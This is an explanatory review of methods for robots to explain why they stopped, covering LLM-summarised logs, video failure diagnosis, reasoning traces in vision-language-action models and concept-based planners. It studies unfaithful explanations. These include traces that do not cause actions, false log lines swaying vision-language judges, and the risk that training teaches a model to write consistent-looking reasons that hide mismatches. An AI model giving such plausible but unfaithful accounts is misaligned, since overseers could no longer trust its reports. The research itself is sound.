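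The 18 runs make 153 pairs, and for each pair the program retrieved facts about how the two runs compared. The program's sentences are accurate but almost unreadable, as in "'Plan X' has makespan 'Plan X makespan'". The researchers gave them to a language model and asked for a shorter, easier version with the same meaning. The most detailed descriptions shrank from an average of 1,789 words to 132. The researchers estimate that this cuts the time needed to listen to one from 12 minutes to less than a minute.

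They checked whether the meaning had survived by measuring how similar the words in the two versions were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the level of detail. This measure can't establish their conclusion that the explanations stayed faithful to the facts, because it counts words and ignores their order. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would count as identical, and "Door D is locked" and "Door D is not locked" would score above 0.8.

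The measure also can't show whether a missing fact was important. In one example, the model's first version describes plan X as typical and plan Y as atypical. When the user asks for something shorter, the new version keeps the description of plan X but leaves out that plan Y is atypical. This hardly matters in a comparison of inspection runs, but the same kind of shortening could leave the battery out of an explanation of why the robot stopped at door D.

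The researchers read through the explanations, looking for anything unexpected. One was 941 words long and listed almost every difference between the two runs. By a standard readability formula, it was even harder to read than the original. The researchers recommend that anyone using the method inspect its output and adjust the instructions to the model.

A stricter check would compare the answer with the source one fact at a time, to find any the model left out, changed or added. This would be feasible for a stop, which usually involves only a few facts. At door D, a program could require every answer to mention both the lock and the battery, and reject any answer containing a number that isn't in the source. If the answer failed, the robot could fall back on a template. Speed may be a bigger problem. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues estimate that an explanation took 10 to 20 seconds on their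 computer, which is a long time to wait in a corridor. A smaller model or a faster computer would help.

### Explanations written without the planner

Some systems give the language model no information about the robot's decision. *Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) describes one for a robot that moves among people. One program captures an image, and a vision-language model writes a caption for it. Another program produces a heat map showing which parts of the image most influenced a neural network. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, then receives the caption and a summary of the heat map and writes one sentence, which the robot says aloud.

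The instructions require the model to begin with "I see" and end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". It might produce "I see two people talking, so I'll go around them." The first half comes from the caption, and the rest is there because the instructions require a rerouting phrase. According to the published design, the program that writes the sentence receives only the caption and the heat map summary, with no route, list of rejected paths or message from the navigation software.

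The heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the output of an image-recognition network. That network doesn't steer the robot, so the heat map isn't evidence of the robot's reasoning. In the published algorithm, the robot also speaks its explanation before the step that changes its path, so it can announce a detour that the navigation software hasn't yet planned. At door D, this system could detect a closed door and announce that it was looking for another way round, even though the planner had already found that there wasn't one.

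The researchers report that the system's output was correct for 82% of 196 images. They compared the output with image labels, so this figure doesn't measure whether the explanations matched the planner's reasons. In a survey of 30 people who watched the robot, 73% agreed that the explanations helped them understand its decisions. The explanations contained no information about those decisions, so the survey shows how convincing a plausible explanation can be.

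In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to the planner of a four-legged guide robot for blind people. Every two or three seconds, the model receives the objects the camera has detected and the points along the route Nav2 has planned. It then describes what is ahead in at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right."

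The planner's information shows whether the route bends to the right, so the second half of that sentence can be checked. But the robot still sometimes told people about turns that weren't there. One of the 12 participants noticed that the robot's announcements didn't match its actions, and was less satisfied with the explanations as a result.

Even a correct description of the route doesn't explain why the robot chose it. The planned points show where the robot will go, and the camera shows a chair. The language model infers that the robot is avoiding the chair, which will usually be right. If the robot moved right because its map contained an old obstacle, "Chair on left, moving right" would still sound like an explanation, even though the chair wasn't the cause. To avoid this error, the planner would also have to report what made the direct route unacceptable. Likewise, when the robot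 stops, an empty route shows only that it has no plan, not why.

### Diagnosing a failure from video

Logs often contain little about physical mistakes. If a cup slips out of a robot's gripper, the log may show only that the gripper closed and the arm moved. Researchers have therefore used cameras to work out what went wrong. REFLECT, which Liu, Bahety and Song introduced in 2023, combines the robot's plan with camera images, depth measurements and sound. According to Love and colleagues, it summarises these and checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If a subgoal failed, a language model looks for a problem in how the robot carried it out. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, the model looks for a problem in the plan.

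*AHA* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a vision-language model on examples of failed robot actions. Its dataset consists of still images and covers seven kinds of failure. *Guardian* (December 2025) also uses still images and covers eleven kinds. *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses video, so a model can follow a mistake as it develops.

Their dataset contains 9,440 failed attempts by robot arms, about 95% of them simulated. For the simulated ones, the researchers wrote a program that performs each task correctly. They then replaced part of it with code that causes an error at a chosen step, so they knew exactly what had gone wrong. There are six kinds of error: skipping a step, choosing the wrong object, reaching the wrong position, turning the gripper to the wrong angle, gripping badly and acting at the wrong time.

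They produced 78,623 question-answer pairs from these videos and some successful attempts. The questions cover what the robot is doing, whether it succeeded, what kind of error occurred, at which step, why, and how to correct it. They used 60,000 of the simulated examples to train Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model, and tested it on other examples.

| Model | Overall score | Score on real videos |
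|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC-7B | 79.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 51.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 27.5 | 51.0 |

Training clearly helped, but the model was only three points ahead of GPT-4o on real videos, which it had never seen in training. The general-purpose models in this comparison are now quite old, so newer ones may well do better.

The score of 79 covers all eight types of question, including ones that only ask about the task, so it doesn't mean that the model found the cause of 79% of failures. For the open-ended questions, another language model marked the answers for correctness, relevance and completeness. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers to the questions about why a failure happened, using the video and a description of the error. The researchers had people check the data, and the checkers agreed closely. But a high mark on one of these questions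 means that the answer is good when judged against GPT-4o's explanation.

Ye and colleagues also used the model to help a real robot arm recover from failures. A VLA controlled the arm in four tasks, with up to five attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the model analyzed the video and suggested a correction. The arm eventually succeeded in 61% of trials with RoboFAC's detailed suggestions, 56% with GPT-4o's and 48% with none. The published rates for each task are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 trials per task. If so, RoboFAC's advantage over GPT-4o is four successes in 80 trials. RoboFAC responded in about 7 seconds, compared with 24 for GPT-4o.

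A correction can be useful even if the cause of the mistake is unknown. If the gripper closed 2 cm to the right of a cube, "move left" is good advice whether the camera was badly calibrated, the VLA's distance estimate was wrong or someone bumped the table. In the dataset, all of these would count as reaching the wrong position. The video model describes the visible mistake but has no access to the process inside the robot that produced it.

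This limits how much video can help explain a deliberate stop. None of RoboFAC's six kinds of error covers a robot that has correctly decided not to go on. A video of the robot at door D would show little more than the nurse can already see. The robot is standing still at a closed door, which fits several kinds of stop. A video model could report that the door was closed and that nobody was nearby, which would help rule out some causes, but the video wouldn't show the battery reserve.

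### When the log and the video disagree

Logs and video contain different information, which is a reason to give a model both, but a false statement in the log can change what the model reports seeing. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) measured this effect on three recent vision-language models in October 2026.

The test used 240 short clips of robots handling objects. People had labelled each clip by whether the robot was getting closer to its goal or losing progress, for example by dropping something it had picked up. The models saw up to 12 frames from each clip and had to choose between the same two labels. From the frames alone, they correctly labelled 78% to 89% of the clips where the robot was losing progress and 87% to 95% of those where it was getting closer to its goal.

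The researchers then added one sentence to the frames and presented it as a line from the robot's log. The sentence described the robot as making progress, described it as losing progress, or, as a neutral comparison, described only how the frames had been recorded. Each claim about progress was worded the same way whether it was true or false for the clip.

Clips where the robot made progress mostly came from the start of a recording, so a model might have guessed the answer without following the movement. To reduce this problem, the main results include only clips that a model judged correctly both forwards and backwards, which required opposite answers. The table shows what happened to these correct judgements when the robot was losing progress.

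| Model | Correct judgements | Changed after a false log line | Changed after a neutral line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |

The false line changed the models' judgements more often than the neutral line did, by 10 to 35 percentage points. The rows cover different sets of clips, so comparing them doesn't rank the models fairly. On the 56 clips that all three models had judged correctly, the difference was 2 points for Gemini, 16 for Qwen and 21 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

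False reports of trouble had an even larger effect. When the robot was making progress but the log line indicated otherwise, the differences were 13, 38 and 56 points. This is worrying for explaining stops, because a stopped robot's log is likely to contain reports of trouble. If a failure monitor raises a false alarm while a robot arm is working normally, a vision-language model that receives the alarm with the video could describe a failure that never happened.

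More specific claims can be more persuasive. Zhao and Yang had another language model write eight messages for each task, each with the claim that the robot had completed it. They kept the first one that changed a model's judgement, then asked again to check that the change recurred. These messages changed 37 of Qwen's 73 correct judgements, while unrelated messages chosen in the same way changed 7. The completion messages had no detectable effect on Gemini. In one clip, a robot was supposed to pass a pen from its left arm to its right. From the frames alone, Qwen correctly answered that the right arm never took the pen. When given a message with the claim that the robot had passed the pen, Qwen changed its answer and cited the log as confirmation.

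Real logs can contain such errors without any intent to deceive the model. Zhao and Yang give the example of a controller that reports success after an object has slipped. The software may have reported success because the arm completed its movement, without checking whether the object was still in the gripper.

False log lines misled the models much less often when the researchers warned them that the log might be inaccurate and told them to judge from the frames. With this warning, the false progress line changed only 1 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct judgements, compared with 32 without the warning. On clips of lost progress with false log lines, the warning raised Gemini's accuracy from 73% to 91% and Qwen's from 58% to 81%.

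But the warning also made the models less responsive to true log lines. On the same clips, a true line had raised Gemini's accuracy by 12 percentage points over a neutral one, but this benefit disappeared with the warning. Qwen's benefit fell from 19 points to 13. A gentler instruction told the models to describe the visible changes first and to use the log only where it agreed with the frames. This preserved some of Gemini's benefit but barely protected Qwen when the robot was losing progress.

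The experiment has limits. The log lines were artificial, two of the models ran with little reasoning and the third with none, and the models judged progress rather than explaining why a robot had stopped. Real logs contain information that the frames don't, so ignoring them could do more harm than it did in the experiment. At door D, a model told to trust only the camera would have no information about the battery.

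Zhao and Yang recommend leaving out the log when a model has to judge something visible. An interface for the hospital robot could first give a vision-language model only the camera image and ask whether the door looks open or closed. It would take the battery level and the rejected routes from the log, and then compare the model's answer with the log. If the image and the log disagreed about the door, the robot could report both, as it could with a conflicting scanner measurement.

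## Robots that write out their reasons before acting

A language model that answers from a robot's logs or video has no access to the computation that moved the robot. A reasoning VLA seems to avoid this problem, because the network that controls the robot also writes a short text, called a reasoning trace, before it outputs a movement.

If such a network controlled the hospital robot, it might write "Door D is closed, so I should wait" and then output a speed of zero. When the nurse asks why the robot stopped, the interface could show her that sentence. The sentence is very plausible, since the network wrote it just before stopping the robot. It could still be unfaithful, because the network may have output zero for some other reason.

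### How one network produces text and movement

Many reasoning VLAs use a method called embodied chain-of-thought, which *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes. At each step, the VLA receives a camera image and an instruction. Before it outputs an action, it writes out the task, a plan, the current subtask, a description of the next movement and a list of the objects it has located. While a robot arm puts a banana on a plate, most of this text stays the same from step to step, but the description of the next movement keeps changing. Writing all of it takes time, and in the paper's simulated tests the original method needed about five seconds per step.

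Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, express this process as a product of two probabilities:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Here o is the robot's observation, z is the trace and a is the action. The VLA writes the trace based on the observation, then chooses the action based on both. Because o is also in the last term, the image can affect the action without going through the text. For example, the hospital robot could write that door D is closed but output zero speed because of a trolley in the same image.

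*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters whether the part of a robot that controls movement can read the robot's written reasons. The researchers used a common design in which a large vision-language model writes the reasons and a smaller network, the action expert, turns the large model's internal values into movements. They trained three versions on the same data. The first never learned to write reasons. The second learned to write them, and its action expert could read them. The third also learned to write them, but the researchers blocked its action expert from reading them.

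| Version | Success on varied robot-arm tasks | Driving score | Time per step (arm / driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned to write reasons | 67.6% | 46.4% | 147 / 127 ms |
| Action expert reads the reasons | 73.5% | 52.3% | 495 / 269 ms |
| Action expert can't read the reasons | 72.9% | 52.5% | 147 / 127 ms |

Learning to write reasons was clearly helpful, but reading them made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the training improving the large model's internal values, which the action expert uses either way. The reasons are also based on an image and instruction that the action expert already has, so they add no new information.

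The third version can act without writing anything first. Lu and colleagues suggest that it could write its trace while the robot is moving, to help people interpret what the robot is doing. Such a trace could not have caused the movement, because the network had computed the movement before writing the trace. Someone reading the trace on a screen could not tell that it was written in this order.

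The text matters much more when it serves as memory. In one simulated task, a robot has to press a button a set number of times, but the image doesn't show how many presses it has made. The two versions that write text add each subtask to a list and read the list at later steps. They succeeded in 73% and 74% of trials, compared with 8% for the version without a list. If a robot with a list stopped pressing and someone asked why, the list would contain a real cause of the stop.

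### Reading the trace or asking afterwards

When the nurse asks why the robot stopped, the interface can look up the trace from before the stop or have the VLA write a new answer. The two may look the same on a screen, but the VLA produces the new answer from her question, the current image and whatever history the engineers include in the input. Unless that history contains the old trace, the VLA has to infer the reason much as a language model does from logs, and it may likewise attribute the stop to something that happened afterward.

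Later events can't change a saved trace, so it is better evidence. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied a VLA that writes a new trace every ten simulation steps. A robot that kept doing this while stopped in front of door D would soon have many traces that describe it standing still, so the interface has to choose the last trace from before the stop. Even that trace won't explain the stop if the safety controller or another component ordered it.

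*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how accurately VLAs answer questions about their own past actions. It tests whether models understand what affects a car's behaviour. In one example, a car approaches a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The light is a reason to proceed. The pedestrian would matter only if she stepped into the road, and the parked car doesn't matter.

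They tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models on questions like these. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. They also asked for the path the car should take if the scene were different. Across models, accuracy on the questions had no statistically detectable relationship with accuracy on the paths. With so few models, the test could easily miss a weak relationship, and the questions were about the scene rather than the model's own decisions. Still, a VLA can evidently answer questions about traffic well without planning its path on the same basis.

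Training a model to drive may also make it worse at explaining. Where they could, the researchers compared each driving VLA with the general-purpose model that shares its language backbone. The driving VLA scored lower on the questions every time, by 2 to 34 percentage points.

### When one model talks and another moves the robot

Some systems use separate models for talking and for moving the robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which one model reasons about the task and communicates with people, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the robot's movements. The first model will often give better answers than a VLA would, because it hasn't lost language ability through training on movements, but it has to explain movements it didn't compute.

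Suppose a system like this ran the hospital robot. If the talking model sent the instruction "Wait at door D" and the VLA followed it, the saved instruction would be good evidence of why the robot stopped. If the talking model sent "Go through door D" and the VLA stopped anyway, the talking model would have evidence only that its instruction failed, and any cause it gave would be a guess based on the camera image. The same would be true of any successor that keeps the two models separate, unless the VLA also writes a trace and passes it to the talking model.

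Timing can cause further errors. Lu and colleagues note that in such designs the larger model often runs more slowly than the controller, which then acts on output based on an earlier image. The larger model's newest text may therefore describe a scene that did not influence the latest movement. Engineers would need to log which text the controller was using when the robot stopped.

### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

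Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance. The traces in Lu and colleagues' third version are functional because learning to write them improved the robot's performance. However, the current trace does not affect which action the robot currently selects.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness can be judged from the traces and actions that a VLA normally produces. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns whether the trace really helps cause the action, and researchers can test it only by intervening. For example, they can replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in a driving VLA's trace, leave the image unchanged and see where the car goes. If the VLA is mechanistically faithful, then:

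p(a | do(z = "turn right"), o) = p(a | "turn right")

The "do" means that the researchers set the text themselves. The observation o is missing from the right-hand side because the image is allowed to affect the action only through the text. A car that fully met this very strict requirement would steer badly, because the words "turn right" don't specify how sharply the road bends. For a stop, it would be enough to replace "wait" with "drive through" and see whether the robot still stops, which is a weaker test.

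Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran tests of this kind on four driving VLAs. In one type of edit, they changed "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" to a statement that the path was clear. In others, they inserted a decision from a different scene, replaced the text with meaningless filler or deleted it. Because a network can react to any change in wording, they also measured the effect of paraphrasing each trace and subtracted it.

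Reversing the meaning of the written reasons changed the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so the text may still have had some effect. But if a car stops because of what it has written about a pedestrian, changing the text to say that the road is clear should change the path a lot.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar result. Driving models trained without the reasoning text planned almost as well as models trained with it, but removing data about the car's own motion and its route from training made planning much worse. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

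Trinh and colleagues found a much larger effect in a simulated robot arm. They replaced object names in the arm's instruction, its trace or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They then measured how often the arm completed the original task.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
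| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct trace raised success by almost 48 percentage points. The image and instruction were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the trace. Success was still 38 points below normal, whereas the researchers had predicted before the test that it would come within 5 to 15 points.

These ten tasks all took place in one scene, so the image couldn't indicate which task the arm should do. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene gave more information about the goal, a wrong trace reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. The same network can therefore depend heavily on its trace for one decision and hardly at all for another. At door D, the trace would probably matter little if the robot stopped because of a door it could see, but it might matter more if the robot stopped because someone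 had told it to stay out of the ward until noon.

### Making the robot act before it finishes writing

Duan and colleagues used a different test, often called early answering. They made the VLA output an action after only the first i parts of its trace and compared this with the action it chose after the full trace:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Aᵢ is the early action, A is the final one, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. If a robot's early action is a speed of 0.5 and a turn of 0.1, and its final action is zero for both, the score is 0.6. A score of zero means the rest of the text didn't change the action. Duan and colleagues treat higher scores as a sign of greater faithfulness.

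They built two faster versions of embodied chain-of-thought. One reuses text from the previous step, and its scores were close to the original's for most parts of the trace. The other updates its text in the background while the robot keeps moving. Its text generally scored lower as an explanation, but an engineer who cared only about performance would choose this version, because on a real robot arm it succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 64% for the original, and took 0.7 seconds per step instead of 5.6.

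The scores were notably low when the VLA wrote no reasoning at all. Taken literally, this means the robot would have done nearly the same thing without a reasoning trace. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they built their VLA from OpenVLA, a model that acts without writing reasons. But cutting the trace off halfway changed the action more than leaving it out did, so part of that effect may come from the unfamiliar, half-finished text rather than from the missing reasons. A comparison with paraphrases, like the one Manalu and colleagues made, would help separate the two causes.

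### A true reason that has no effect

A trace can give the right cause even if the action expert doesn't use it. Suppose the hospital robot's camera detects a closed door, and this causes the network to stop the robot and to write "Door D is closed." If researchers change the text to "Door D is open", the robot still stops, so the trace isn't mechanistically faithful in Foutter and colleagues' sense. But the closed door did cause the stop, so the nurse has received the correct reason.

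To check this, researchers have to change the image, as Manalu and colleagues did for three of their four VLAs. They used an image editor to remove objects named in a trace as the reason for a manoeuvre, such as a pedestrian, along with their shadows and reflections. They then ran the VLA again to see whether both the text and the path changed. From their text and image tests together, they conclude that the reasoning of these VLAs is only weakly connected to their driving.

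The two kinds of test are useful for different purposes. A nurse who wants to get the robot moving mainly needs to know whether opening the door would help, which the image test can predict. An engineer who plans to correct the robot by editing its trace needs to know whether the text affects the action.

### Five checks for consistency

Running interventions during training is generally impractical, so Foutter and colleagues developed a substitute that looks only at whether the text and the action fit together. Their driving VLA writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, then outputs a path. For a car approaching a fallen cyclist, these could be "A cyclist has fallen in my lane", "I need to slow down to avoid the cyclist", "Decelerate and keep lane" and a path with falling speed. The researchers check five things:

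1. Does the description fit the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path also fit the justification?

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five. If the path depended on the image only through these three pieces of text, every step would follow from the one before, and a perfect judge would pass the trace. A trace must therefore pass to be mechanistically faithful.

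Agreement between a robot's explanation and its action isn't sufficient to show that the explanation guided the action, because a VLA can choose its action straight from the image and still write a matching explanation. Suppose the robots in the training data always paused one metre from a door, whether open or closed. The hospital robot might learn to do the same. In front of a closed door, it would write "Door D is closed, so I should wait" and stop. Its description, justification and action would all agree, but it would have stopped even if the door had been open.

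Stops are also unusually easy to match with text, because a speed of zero fits almost any sentence that ends with "so I should wait". A car's path around a cyclist has a shape and a speed that can be inconsistent with the explanation. The fourth and fifth checks would therefore catch fewer errors at door D than on the road.

### Training a model to be consistent

Before training their own model, Foutter and colleagues examined whether better driving comes with better explanations. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA from NVIDIA, on 200 samples. One version had learned from examples, and the other had been trained further with rewards. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared these judgements with the accuracy of the paths.

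The rewarded version's steering improved most reliably where its text was better too. But it also improved in cases where neither version's text fitted the scene or the earlier version's text was better. The researchers call the relationship inconclusive, which seems right because dividing 200 samples into so many categories leaves few in each.

They then built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model that judges each of the five checks separately. They trained it on labels written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on examples outside its training data.

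Finally, they trained a driving VLA with rewards for accurate paths and for passing Pinocchio's checks. The training data came from the United States, and the table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

| | Before rewards | Rewarded for paths only | Rewarded for paths and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Justification follows from description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
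| Manoeuvre follows from justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Path fits justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| Passes all five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 6.117 | 4.169 | 4.324 |

The share of fully consistent traces rose from 27.7% to 61.4%, but path error was about 4% higher than with rewards for paths alone. It was still far below the starting model's. Before the rewards, the traces were weakest in their links to the image and the path. The manoeuvre nearly always followed from the justification, so the text alone would have seemed sensible to a reader.

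Pinocchio accounts for only part of the improvement. Another version, rewarded for reasoning that matched an expert's, reached 57.5%. Gemini also supplied both the critic's training labels and the final scores, so the VLA may partly have learned to write reasoning that Gemini scores highly. Almost four in ten traces still failed at least one check.

### Cars facing hazards that weren't there

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard to the images, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. A model succeeded only if its path was an appropriate response to the hazard and its text identified the hazard and gave it as the reason for the path.

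The model trained with Pinocchio did best but succeeded in only 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5 and 4.5% for the model rewarded only for its paths. In a set of 66 scenes, the difference between 7.6% and 4.5% is five successes against three, which is too small to show that training for consistency helped. The images were also unlike any in the models' training data, and the researchers treat the results only as a rough indication.

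When text and path were scored separately, the best model's path responded properly in 31.8% of scenes (21), but its text did so in only 18.2% (12). In at least nine scenes, therefore, the car reacted to the hazard but its written reasoning did not properly account for it. A passenger who asked why the car had braked would have got an answer that left out the fire or the cyclist.

The opposite also happened in one scene with an added cyclist. The model rewarded only for its paths wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The Pinocchio-trained model wrote that it needed to slow down and did. By comparing the text with the planned speed, a simple program could catch both errors before the car moved.

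### Choosing a movement that carries out the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a check of this kind for a simulated robot arm. They noticed that their VLA often wrote a correct plan and then failed to follow it. For example, it would write that it needed to pick up the soup, but then grasp the cream cheese instead. On familiar tasks in their smallest dataset, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

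Their method works in three steps each time the VLA writes a new plan:

1. The VLA generates up to ten possible sequences of movements for the plan.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each one.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The method raised success on familiar tasks to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. When the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, success fell to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next-best method. Checking ten candidates took about a third of a second.

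All of these tests were in simulation, where the researchers could predict each result with a copy of the same simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and either could be wrong. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially about small details of how the gripper touched an object. The method can't produce anything better than the best of the ten candidates.

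The check makes the text affect the movement, because a different plan would let a different candidate through. It doesn't explain why the VLA wrote that plan. If the VLA planned to pick up the wrong object, the check would make it do so more reliably.

The rejected candidates could help explain a stop. If none passed, the engineers could have the robot stop and report, "I planned to pick up the soup, but none of the ten movements I simulated would have done it." A failure detector that outputs only a score couldn't provide this explanation.

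### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied the faithfulness of written reasoning for longer in language models than in robots. Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in realistic settings in 2025, according to Foutter and colleagues. Trinh and colleagues describe a more reassuring result from Emmons and colleagues the same year. When a language model can't solve a task without writing out its steps, the computation has to appear in the text. When Emmons and colleagues inserted a wrong step, the final answer changed to match it.

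Both results come from models that answer in words, so they carry over to robots only in part. The warning probably carries over well, because a robot's network can also choose an action from the image without using the text. The reassurance applies only to tasks where the robot needs the text, such as counting button presses and perhaps making a long delivery with several stages. It doesn't apply to stopping in front of a closed door, which a network can learn to do from the image alone.

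These studies also examine text that a model writes before its answer, so they provide even less support for an explanation that the nurse asks for two minutes after the stop.

### How useful traces are

Traces often improve performance, as their supporters point out, but Lu and colleagues got nearly the same improvement when the action expert couldn't read the text. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, dropped the text altogether. They argue that a sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers so many movements that it gives little guidance about the next one. Their VLA instead produces "continuous thoughts", lists of numbers that it never turns into words. It averaged 64% success on a set of deliberately altered tasks, compared with 58% for a strong existing VLA. If designs like this prove better, the most capable robots may have no trace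 to read.

The argument that traces help people find and correct errors is stronger. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, who developed embodied chain-of-thought. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when the trace was rewritten once per attempt using a person's feedback. The corrections could help only because the text affected the robot's actions. When a car writes that it should slow down but plans to speed up, the mismatch is a clear warning even if nobody knows which part of the network went wrong.

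Training for consistency makes such mismatches rarer, which is good if the text and the action now share a cause. But a VLA could also learn to write explanations that better match its actions without changing how it chooses them. The text would then be just as unfaithful, without the mismatches that used to reveal it. Developers can't distinguish between these two outcomes using consistency scores, so they would need to repeat the intervention tests after training.

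If the hospital's engineers don't build a network whose action has to pass through the explanation, they could still run those tests on recorded stops. They could take 100 cases where the robot wrote that a door was closed, edit each image to show the door open, and run the VLA again. If the robot drove on in 95 of them, the engineers would have good grounds to let the interface tell the nurse, "I stopped because door D looks closed." If it still stopped in most of them, the interface should say only, "Just before I stopped, I wrote that door D was closed. I can't confirm that this was the reason."

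## Explanations built into the planning network

A reasoning VLA explains itself in text, but the camera image can still affect its movements without going through that text. Engineers can avoid this by rebuilding the last part of a planning network so that its choices have to pass through concepts people understand. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) did this with CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They work mainly at MIT and the driverless taxi company Motional. Much of the technical detail below comes from their 2024 preprint of the same title.

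### How CW-Net chooses a path

The car's perception software turns its sensor readings into a description of the scene, with the road users, the map and the route. The original planner, without CW-Net, then works in four steps:

1. A generator proposes several trajectories, which are paths the car could follow over the next few seconds.
2. An encoder turns the scene into a list of numbers, h.
3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each trajectory τᵢ into a new list of numbers.
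4. A final layer turns each of these lists into a single reward, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest one.

The planner learned its reward from 80 hours of expert driving, and the reward measures how closely a trajectory resembles human driving. An engineer can read the rewards, but the numbers behind them have no obvious meaning.

CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces the final layer with two new ones. A classifier, C, gives each trajectory a score for every concept on a fixed list, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". A new final layer, R′, then computes the reward from these scores alone:

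r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The researchers trained the classifier on scenes with labelled concepts, and trained the new final layer to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. They kept the rest of the network fixed. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the published version learned its concepts from 130 million examples. In the preprint's simulations, adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1% on every measure.

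Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful because the final layer's only input is the concept scores. If the scores stay the same, so do the rewards, whatever else changes in the scene. So anything that makes the car switch from one available trajectory to another must do so by changing the scores. The design therefore guarantees something close to the strict condition that Foutter and colleagues set for written reasoning. Tomov, who works at Motional and helped develop the method, contrasts it in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) with natural-language explanations, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate.

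The guarantee covers all the scores together, so it doesn't identify which concept led the car to choose one trajectory over another. Each trajectory has its own scores, and the car's display shows the chosen trajectory's scores as percentages. Suppose the car can stop or drive on, and its final layer adds up weighted scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Stop | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
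| Score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" (weight 0.6) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Score for "Close to another vehicle" (weight 0.3) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The display would show about 88% for the stopped vehicle and 73% for the nearby one. The nearby vehicle has no effect on the choice because it adds 0.3 to each reward, but its percentage makes it look like a second reason for stopping. To answer "Why did you stop rather than drive on?", an interface would need to compare the two trajectories' scores.

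The concepts also don't influence which trajectories the generator proposes. If a lorry blocks the lane and the generator proposes no way around it, the scores can show why stopping beat the other proposals, but not why the generator left out a route around the lorry.

### The stop beside parked cars

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and a support engineer and a researcher rode along. In three situations, the display led the driver to revise an explanation that had seemed obvious.

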